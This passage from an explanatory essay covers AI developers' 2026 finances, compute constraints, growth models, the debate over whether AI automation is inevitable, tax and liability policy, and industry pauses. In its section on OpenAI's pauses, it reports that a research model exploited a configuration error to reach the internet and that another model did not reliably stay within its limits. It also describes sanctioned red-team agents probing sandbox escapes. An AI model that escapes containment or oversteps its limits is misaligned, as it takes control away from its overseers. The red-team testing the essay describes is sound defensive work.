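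Revenue growth also slowed, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that second-quarter revenue grew 1,368% from a year earlier, while compute costs grew 300%. For the third quarter, CNN Chile reports growth of 1,127% in revenue and 382% in compute costs. Revenue is still growing much faster than compute costs, but the gap between the two growth rates has narrowed.

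Grandhi reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. This is clearer evidence that a developer with old models would quickly lose customers to rivals than that new models enlarge the market. Customers evidently prefer the newest model, but many switch to each new Anthropic release because it costs about the same as the old one, and they might have kept paying for the old one if nothing better existed.

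Spending by existing customers is better evidence on that point. The Indian Express reported that for every $100 customers had spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, after allowing for those who had left. A ninefold rise within a year would be hard to explain if the tools had not become more useful, although employees getting used to them may also have contributed.

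OpenAI still depends on investors. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* puts its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent more than two dollars for each dollar of sales, roughly Anthropic's ratio in 2025. Two developers with comparable models can be at very different points in the funding loop, so Anthropic's accounts shouldn't be taken as typical.

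A developer can also fail by misjudging growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that if he planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt", according to Hindustan Times. For example, a company with sales of $10 billion might expect $100 billion next year and commit to spending $60 billion on compute. If sales grew fivefold to $50 billion, it still couldn't cover the compute, let alone its staff.

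Some sales help competitors catch up. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI developers that train their own models on Claude's answers. A rival that does this gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research for the price of the tokens.

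### GATE, a model of the whole cycle

To see where the cycle might lead, economists need to connect the pieces. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates it for the whole world economy. It repeats five steps:

1. The economy invests in chips, factories and data centres, and in research on hardware and software.
2. This investment adds to effective compute, with delays and rising costs if the economy tries to build too fast.
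3. More effective compute for training raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and more for running models raises the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
4. AI, people and ordinary capital together produce output.
5. People consume some of the output and the economy reinvests the rest, partly in AI.

The fourth step depends on what displaced workers do. *GATE* offers two extremes, in which they either move smoothly to tasks AI can't do or leave work for good. Suppose a simplified economy has 100 workers and 100 tasks, output requires every task in equal amounts, and there are as many machines as can be used for any task AI can do. If AI takes over 20 tasks and the displaced workers move, 100 people share 80 tasks and output rises by a quarter. If AI takes over 50 tasks, output doubles, and with 90 tasks it rises tenfold. If the displaced workers leave instead, one person is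 still doing each remaining task and output doesn't rise.

In the first case, later steps also matter much more than early ones, because going from 90 automated tasks to 95 doubles output again. This is how a model like *GATE* can produce years of slow growth and then a sudden acceleration.

*GATE* assumes a single benevolent planner who chooses how much the world saves and invests to maximize consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this assumption to avoid guessing how AI markets will work, but it leaves out the captured share, which is central to who pays. The planner gains the full benefit of each automated task, so it has much more reason to pay for the next one than a developer that keeps 8% of the benefit. But real developers may invest more than a planner would, because each hopes to take sales from the others. An optional setting reduces investment to reflect benefits that investors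 can't collect, but the user has to choose the size of the reduction.

Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* also ignores data, treats algorithmic progress as a single number and does not distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks. Its list of tasks is fixed, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo expect cheap labour to encourage the invention of new tasks for people. The model is most useful for seeing how the result changes with the assumptions, and it gives little reason to believe any particular date.

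### How long revenue can keep multiplying

The loop can't grow at its recent speed for long, since the world spends a limited amount on work. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's is less certain. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that it was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed people who had seen the finances. But Gulf News says OpenAI told investors it was roughly $50 billion at the end of that month, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in October or November.

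With the lower figure for OpenAI, the two developers together earn about $131 billion a year. The $3 trillion that cloud companies need is 23 times that, and the world's $66 trillion wage bill is about 500 times that. With the higher figure, the multiples are 20 and 440. The two companies also count revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, so even a confirmed total would be approximate.

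| Yearly growth from $131 billion | Time to reach $3 trillion | Time to reach $66 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 times | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 7.7 years | 15 years |

Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, according to figures in Financial Express. If both developers kept growing tenfold a year, their sales would equal total wages worldwide by the middle of 2029. Employers would stop buying long before then. If AI did every paid job in the world and its sellers captured 25% of the wages, they would earn $16.5 trillion a year. The two developers would reach that amount in under four and a half years if their sales tripled annually.

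The ceiling on revenue isn't completely fixed, because AI could make the world richer and some customers will buy things that nobody was ever paid to make. But even if the economy doubled in size, revenue that tripled every year would use up the extra room in less than eight months. Growth has to slow sharply within a few years, and the slowdown seems to have begun. Anthropic's annualized revenue growth fell from 33-fold in the second quarter to less than fivefold in the third.

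AI progress can continue even if revenue growth slows. A company with steady sales of $3 trillion could spend more on research each year than the whole industry has spent so far. But slower growth puts at risk any developer that has already ordered compute on the assumption of faster growth. It also threatens the steady gains on the ECI, which depend on compute that keeps multiplying.

### Slow customers and scarce chips

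The loop could slow well before developers run out of wages to replace, partly because employers take time to reorganise their work. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. If a model is out of date after six months and an employer needs two years to make good use of it, the developer may earn most of the money from a new ability after rivals have copied it.

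Tasks that resist automation are another obstacle. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call them weak links, because output depends on the slowest part of the work. If an economy spends 2% of its income on software and other goods can't easily replace it, even free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. In their model, calibrated on the history of automation in the United States, growth accelerates, but so slowly that output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and 19% higher in 2060.

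Their result conflicts with the faster scenarios that *GATE* can produce, although both models include bottlenecks. The main disagreement is over how soon AI will be able to do the last remaining tasks. The history of narrower machines may be a poor guide to this, but physical work, legal responsibility and customers' preference for dealing with a person may all keep humans doing some tasks for a long time.

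Weak links also limit output more than they limit a developer's sales. If ten workers each do a different task, an employer who automates nine of the tasks can save nine people's pay, even if the tenth task prevents the firm from producing any more. So the developer can earn a lot from automation that does little for economic growth, at least until it has replaced the workers who do the easier tasks.

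Shortages of chips and power limit how much compute money can buy. If the world's factories can make only a certain number of advanced chips this year, developers that double their budgets will mostly pay higher prices for the same chips. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that this is already happening to some extent. According to Financial Express, the company also warns investors that it relies on advanced chips made in Taiwan, so a war or an earthquake there could cut off the supply no matter how much developers offered to pay.

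Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. According to The Economist, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 data-centre projects were cancelled in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. The $85 billion is about a ninth of what the five largest technology companies may spend on capital in 2026.

Eventually the world economy would be too small to fund continued growth in AI computing capacity. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and each dollar buys 40% more compute every year, spending has to grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the $780 billion that those five companies may spend in 2026 would grow to a tenth of world output in a little over three years and all of it in about six. The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem "running out of GDP".

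#### If compute grows more slowly

How much progress would suffer depends on whether better methods need more compute. They may, since researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker measure progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and they conclude that the growth of time horizons should be proportional to the growth of compute.

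The table below uses the ECI formula to estimate roughly how slower compute growth would affect capability. The middle column assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year regardless of compute growth. The last column assumes, as Whitfill et al. do, that all progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

| Yearly growth of compute | ECI points a year if methods improve regardless | ECI points a year if methods need compute |
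|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 15 | 15 |
| 2 times | 12 | 9 |
| 1.4 times | 9 | 4 |
| None | 7 | 0 |

The third row shows roughly what would happen if budgets stopped growing and chips kept getting cheaper at the rate assumed above. Progress would slow by two-fifths or by nearly three-quarters. Whitfill and his co-authors apply their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute, and find that AI systems able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

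Some independent evidence supports the pessimistic column. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that new training methods have helped large models much more than small ones. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest. If compute stopped growing, researchers might soon run out of improvements that work at the scale available to them. But developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them, and they could look for others if compute became scarce. Nobody has yet seen a long slowdown in compute growth, so the choice between the columns remains largely a matter of judgement.

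### Automating AI research

Developers could also raise algorithmic efficiency by having AI do more of their research. This would automate paid work, but saving on pay is a minor part of the motive. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost an average of $500,000 a year, replacing all of them would save about $2.7 billion a year, less than the company spent on compute in an average month of the third quarter. More than $13 billion of its revenue in that quarter came from models released in the previous six months. A developer that fell a few months behind could therefore lose much more in sales than it would save by replacing researchers.

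Using AI to speed up AI research might also produce compounding gains, which saving money on accountants cannot. If AI makes research faster, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up research again. Anthropic told investors that it needed to close this loop to keep up with its rivals.

#### What developers report

Developers publish several measures of how much AI already helps them. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, Financial Express reports. According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had reported an increase of about eight times by the second quarter, counting lines of code that colleagues accepted. It seems much more likely that the two figures count different things than that output grew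 more than fivefold in three months.

Neither figure measures research, of which code is only one part. Demirer and colleagues found that a large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. A model may also write 300 lines where an engineer would have written 50.

Surveys can measure productivity directly, but people judge their own productivity poorly. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers elsewhere gave figures between 1.4 and two in a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the experiment is mainly a reason to distrust self-reports.

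Some tests come closer to research itself. Favaro and Clark compared models' decisions about what to try next with people's, and found that Claude Mythos Preview chose better than people in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but they still often fail at complicated debugging.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used this compute for experiments, so it must think the coding models are worth the compute. But OpenAI didn't say what the share was, and it may still be small if it started very small.

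#### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback must be for progress to go on accelerating without more researchers or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows, which they put at about one for one
- how much research effort grows for each additional ECI point
- how much the ECI rises with algorithmic efficiency, which is the 6.5 in the formula above

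If the product is greater than one, progress accelerates by itself. With these values, each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

They estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools gave no clear benefit. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. One extra point then leads to better methods worth another 0.56 points, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on. These shrinking additions total about 1.3 points. Feedback of this strength would more than double the effect of any improvement, but progress would not keep accelerating without new researchers and compute.

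The answer is sensitive to the inputs. The table shows the results of the same calculation with other estimates of the productivity gain, and with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress instead of the one Cunningham and colleagues use. A number above one means progress sustains its own acceleration.

| Gain in research productivity since early 2025 | Gain per ECI point | Points from each extra point if efficiency triples yearly | Points from each extra point if it grows tenfold |
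|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate, and that gains on individual tasks raise total research output by less, because research also needs compute for experiments. They also think the benefit of each point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current figure. They conclude that AI progress probably doesn't sustain its own acceleration now, but could before long.

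Even if it began to, the acceleration might soon stop. Suppose half the compute for a training run goes to a step that AI is good at improving and half to a step that it isn't. If AI makes the first step a thousand times more efficient, the run still needs about half the original compute. Acceleration would then stop until AI learned to improve the other step.

Progress could also stay limited to work that computers can check, such as mathematics and software. Models would then improve very quickly at AI research but only slowly at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. Developers would still have an advantage in selling coding tools, but their share of the roughly $30 trillion the world pays for cognitive work would grow much more slowly than the models' test scores.

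Forecasters disagree about this. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The typical expert said 20% and the typical superforecaster said 8%. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. He knows more about the state of the research than most forecasters, but he also has more reason to be optimistic. His prediction could come true without the growth rate tripling, since such a system might still be limited by the available compute.

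These calculations leave out revenue, which Cunningham and colleagues set aside because it works more slowly. Their full model includes it, and the different kinds of feedback add together. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled and the best ECI score has risen by 14 points, so each point corresponds to about 8% more revenue. If developers spent that increase on training compute, 8% more compute would add half a point. Research would add another 0.56, so each extra point would produce slightly more than one further point.

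That calculation leans toward overstating the funding loop. Much of the revenue growth comes from customers who are only now starting to use abilities that models already had, and the estimate for research assumes the fourfold gain. With a twofold gain the total is about 0.8, although both totals leave out the additional compute for experiments. The money also takes years to have its effect, since some of the capacity Anthropic is now reserving won't arrive until 2031.

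## Whether the motive makes continued progress unavoidable

Even if AI revenue keeps paying for better AI, people could interrupt the cycle. A legislature could tax that revenue, a developer could refuse to train its next model, or governments could agree to limit AI development. Some people in the industry think none of this would matter for long, because the reward for automating work is so large that if anyone held back, somebody else would pursue it.

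Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make this case most fully. The three founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can slow but can't keep from the valley floor. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist somebody soon makes the next. One inventor's refusal therefore changes little.
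2. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, those who refuse it fall behind those who adopt it, so attempts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that does whole jobs without people offers such an advantage, and a country that abstained would forgo enormous wealth.
4. Such AI will therefore arrive whatever anyone decides, and people can choose only whether to hasten it.

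Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation can delay a technology. Their argument rules out abandonment (nobody builds the technology) and, in the long run, diversion (money and talent go into a different technology that meets some of the same needs). A 20-year delay would be consistent with their argument, but it would ruin a developer that has already ordered its compute for 2028.

### Whether somebody else would invent it

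Inventors have often made the same thing independently at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

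These cases show that one inventor's refusal rarely matters when others are working on the same problem, but they are weaker evidence about a decision that affects all the inventors at once. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30% chance of reaching some new ability this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, and it falls only to 76% if one of them drops out. If a law or a chip shortage instead halves every developer's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 56%. Simultaneous inventions are also a biased sample, because there is no record of what people could have invented but didn't.

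*Technocalvinism*, Drago's claim-by-claim reply to the essay, takes its title from John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations reached independently. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but people can push carts, and slaves were already carrying the Aztecs' goods. If the historians are right, the case fits the second premise quite well, since the wheel was worth less to the Aztecs than to the Spanish. It still counts against the first premise, because the Aztecs had everything they needed to make a cart.

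Drago also argues that a few decisions brought today's AI forward by decades. Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models, instead of keeping it secret. Donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's early work, and the company released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Different decisions could well have delayed the boom, but a delay of decades is hard to believe if the necessary compute became available only around 2020. Several years seems more plausible.

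The essay ends by inviting software engineers to work for Mechanize. Drago finds this odd, because nobody needs to recruit for an inevitable cause. But a person can be sure that automation is coming and still want it sooner, or want to own the technology. Drago also has a commercial interest, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users.

### Profitable technologies that people held back

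Testing the second premise requires examples of technologies that would have been profitable but that people slowed or abandoned. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, collected several in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". They are useful precedents only if the lost profit was comparable to AI's and competitors were free to pursue it.

| Technology | What happened | Size of the lost reward | Could rivals take it? |
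|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Several rich countries stopped building reactors | Modest, because coal and gas also make electricity | Yes, but they gained little |
| Strep A vaccines | US regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Many lives, but mostly in poor countries | Yes, but few tried |
| Genetically modified crops | Europe grew very few | Billions of dollars a year | Yes, and farmers in the Americas did |
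| Early genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, then resumed under safety rules | Very large, though nobody knew that yet | Yes, but the pause was short |
| Cloning or editing human embryos | Almost nobody tries it, and China jailed a scientist who did | Uncertain, and decades away | Yes, but slowly |
| Biological weapons | Most countries banned them in a 1972 treaty | Military, not commercial | Yes, and the Soviet Union secretly did |

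The examples on this list show that people don't always build what pays. But none of them involved both a reward on the scale of the world's total wages and rivals who could collect it within a few years. Genetically modified crops come closest, since the business moved elsewhere when Europe refused them.

Barnett and colleagues anticipate two of these examples. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because it had substitutes, whereas nuclear weapons had none and spread despite efforts to stop them. They add that human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago calls this reasoning unfalsifiable, because any technology that people give up can afterwards be classed as not decisive. The objection is fair unless somebody estimates the advantage beforehand, which was possible for nuclear weapons in 1945. About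 nine countries have them today. Several others, including Sweden and South Korea, started programmes and stopped, partly because an ally's protection or a treaty seemed a better option. The main rivals kept their weapons, which supports the premise, but many countries that could have built nuclear weapons still have none.

The essay's examples of failed control also differ from AI in how easily people could evade the rules. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but anyone could send the software abroad at almost no cost. Training a leading AI model takes a vast data centre and chips that only a few factories can make, so a government can find the people doing it. But once a developer releases a model's weights, restricting the model is about as hard as restricting encryption was. Limits on training are therefore more likely to work than limits on use.

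### What abstaining would cost

The third premise depends on how much richer AI makes the countries that adopt it. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one bans AI and grows by 2% a year while the other adopts it. If the adopter grows by 3% a year, it is 10% richer than the other after ten years. At 5% it is a third richer, and at 20% it is five times as rich. Only the last case fits the essay's warning that countries that abstain will quickly fall far behind. Jones and Tonetti forecast that AI automation will raise output by only 4% by 2040. If that is right, a cautious country could abstain for years without great hardship.

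A country can also delay adopting AI rather than abstain forever. If it adopts AI a year late, when the technology is cheaper and more reliable, it might mostly catch up. A developer is much less free to wait, since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. The pressure that Barnett and colleagues describe is therefore stronger for AI companies than for the countries that use their products.

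Proponents of the view that progress is unavoidable also need to show that economic pressure favours machines that replace people over tools that help them. They compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a robot that cleans the room alone. Every additional room needs another cleaner if cleaners use better vacuums, but only another robot if robots do the work. This is a good reason to expect automation wherever machines are reliable and cheap. But investors can't use it to predict when machines will reach that point, and a helpful tool may remain the better product for a long time in a job with one step that no machine can do.

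Drago hopes to divert AI research towards such tools, and takes renewable energy as his model. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when they couldn't compete with coal, and producers learned to make the equipment cheaply as they sold more. He says renewables produce close to half of the world's electricity. They produce about a third, and his figure is nearer their share of generating capacity. Even so, few people expected renewables to grow this much, and their growth is a real case of diversion. But it took decades of public support, and the world still burns a great deal of coal.

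Drago argues that the same could happen in AI because individuals who want help with their work far outnumber firms that want to replace staff, so sellers of tools would learn from their customers faster. He concedes that this advantage could vanish once many people had lost their income. He also favours very capable AI for narrow scientific problems, which might produce new medicines without creating a general replacement for workers. His plan faces a difficulty that solar power didn't, because an employer can take a model built to assist a lawyer and have it do her work instead.

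### Changing the payoff

Governments could change the reward for automation without banning anything. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34%, but software and equipment at only about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that moving from the 2010s tax system to the best combination of rates would raise employment by about 4%.

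Lower taxes on labour would make it cheaper to employ people, both to do the work themselves and to check AI's work. In the example of the routine market summary, if the analyst costs her employer $45 an hour instead of $50, the saving from using AI falls from $55 to $49, so the employer still automates.

A tax on AI has a limited effect because AI accounts for only $8 of the $45 that the employer pays for an automated summary. A 50% tax adds $4, and the tax would have to be almost 700% to make the employer indifferent between automating the summary and having a person write it. But if another task costs $100 by hand and $98 when automated, including the same $8 of AI, a 50% tax is enough to keep the person in the job. The tax would thus mostly prevent automation that saves very little, which is the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo most want to discourage.

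A tax on sales would hurt an unprofitable developer more than a tax on profit. If Anthropic had paid a 10% tax on its sales in the third quarter of 2026 and been unable to raise prices, it would have lost $1.7 billion, nearly three times its actual operating loss. A tax on profit would have cost it nothing, because it made no profit. Developers that spend all their revenue on research can avoid a profit tax for as long as they keep doing so, which gives them another reason to spend.

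#### When a tax on AI makes sense

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should sometimes subsidise AI rather than tax it. In their model, some people are suited to cognitive work and others to manual work, but the government can't base taxes on which kind a person is. It wants to help whichever group earns less, but if it is too generous, the better-paid group will work less and collect the help as well.

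In a short theoretical model with two kinds of worker, cognitive and manual, AI lowers the relative pay of cognitive workers. While they earn more than manual workers, this narrows the gap and makes it easier to redistribute income, so the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax ordinary capital. Once their relative pay has fallen so far that they consider manual jobs, more AI makes redistribution harder, and the best policy reverses. A universal basic income changes neither result. The model leaves out any harm that AI might do besides lowering wages. Office workers in most rich countries still earn more than manual workers, so on this reasoning a tax on AI would be premature.

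In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate Its Effect on Inequality*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) recommend not taxing AI itself if its sellers compete. In their model, as AI improves, pay falls for the workers it replaces, rises faster than output for those who build it, and keeps pace with output for those who only use it. The government can tax the builders to compensate the replaced workers, and everyone can end up better off. The tax doesn't reduce output because people in the model work just as much however heavily they are taxed, though real engineers might work less.

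If one company had a monopoly on AI, it would keep the price high and sell less. Fewer people would lose their work, but there would also be less new wealth to share. Breaking up the monopoly would therefore speed up automation. At first, a tax on the monopolist's profit couldn't fully compensate the people who lost work, but later it could. Compensation wouldn't change employers' reason to automate, and it might even help developers continue by reducing public anger. Amodei said in 2025 that the solution would involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps taxes specifically on AI companies.

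#### Dismissal, liability and research

A European Union law on platform work, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, requires a person to decide whether to close a delivery rider's or driver's account. This protects workers from dismissal by a faulty algorithm, but it does not stop the platform from replacing them with driverless vans.

Stronger rules would make it costly to dismiss an employee and use a machine instead. The firm that could manage with 11 analysts instead of 30 would save about $1.7 million a year. If it had to give the other 19 analysts six months' pay, the $950,000 total would equal seven months of savings. Many firms would avoid the payment by waiting for people to leave, and a new firm with no analysts to dismiss wouldn't owe it. Developers would sell more slowly to established firms and look for customers among new ones.

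Liability could have more influence on what developers invent. In the market-summary example, errors in one summary out of a hundred cost an average of $50 per summary. If the law makes the employer pay, the employer will check more carefully or keep the analyst. If it makes the developer pay, the developer has to raise its price from $8 to $58 or make the model more reliable. Cutting errors to one in a thousand would save the developer $45 a summary, or $450 million on ten million summaries, which would fund a lot of research. Strict liability might therefore slow automation for a few years and then make it easier, because unreliable output is one of the main reasons employers don't use AI unattended. Anthropic already warns investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

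Governments can also pay for research on tools that complement workers. "Steering Technological Progress", by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, finds that such steering is worth more where the welfare system is poor at helping those who lose out. Its value first rises as technology makes labour less valuable, then falls once labour is worth very little, at which point redistribution becomes the better policy. A public programme would not change employers' choices until it produced a tool worth buying. It would also have to be large to influence developers, since Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on compute in three months.

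All of these measures delay or divert automation. If only one country adopts them, some of the automation will move abroad, as the growing of genetically modified crops did.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers chose between safety and speed several times in 2026, and their choices are better evidence of the pressure on them than theory is. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if its peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

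In July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together. They therefore accept most of the second premise but not the conclusion. The letter is strong evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure, since signing it did nothing for their careers or the value of their shares.

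#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

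OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. This cost more than the pauses, since OpenAI gave up a finished product when its revenue had stopped growing. But it hardly abandoned the research. When Anthropic's prospectus appeared a few weeks later, Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, was already looking ahead to a version 6.2.

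#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety work could catch up. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six weeks later Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

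A company has to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. Anthropic also has more legal freedom than most companies to act on his advice. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz nevertheless concluded from the prospectus that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company would pace itself only if the whole industry did.

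On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company, acting alone, had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment (making the model's behaviour match human intentions). He wrote that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Waiting six weeks could therefore be a considerable sacrifice, since a developer with a two-month lead would lose about 70% of it.

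Much of Anthropic's work also continued during the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects went on, though dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the company would still have advanced about 1.8 times as fast over the year as before.

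Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date, and that only Anthropic will decide when its safety is good enough to resume. The prospectus had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors, and the company released new versions of two models ten days before the listing. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous. That seems right, but outsiders can't measure how much Anthropic gave up by delaying.

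Investors did not appear to object. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to its value. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, but a simple theory of commercial pressure would have predicted a fall. Shareholders may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or believed that safer models would sell better.

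Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait restricts Anthropic's own plan to have AI improve AI. If a developer finishes such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait removes 12% of the time it can use its best model to speed up research, and a 90-day wait removes 75%. The actual loss would be smaller because the developer could still use its previous model. The voluntary rule would slow progress only slightly, but the proposed law would slow it seriously.

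#### From promises to rules

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to the Associated Press, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. Its reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves and do not limit how fast they develop models.

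An agreement that did limit speed could be illegal, because US competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back production. By November lawyers were advising developers on this risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). This is one reason restraint needs legislation. Amodei now asks for a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety improves in step. Hours after his essay was published, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News. Both ideas were still proposals in early December.

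Mowshowitz is sceptical of Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of staying at the frontier so that others copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company in second place could set just as good an example. All the restraint developers showed in 2026 is open to the same criticism, because each accepted a delay of some weeks or gave up a product but kept its place at the frontier.

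### Rivalry between countries

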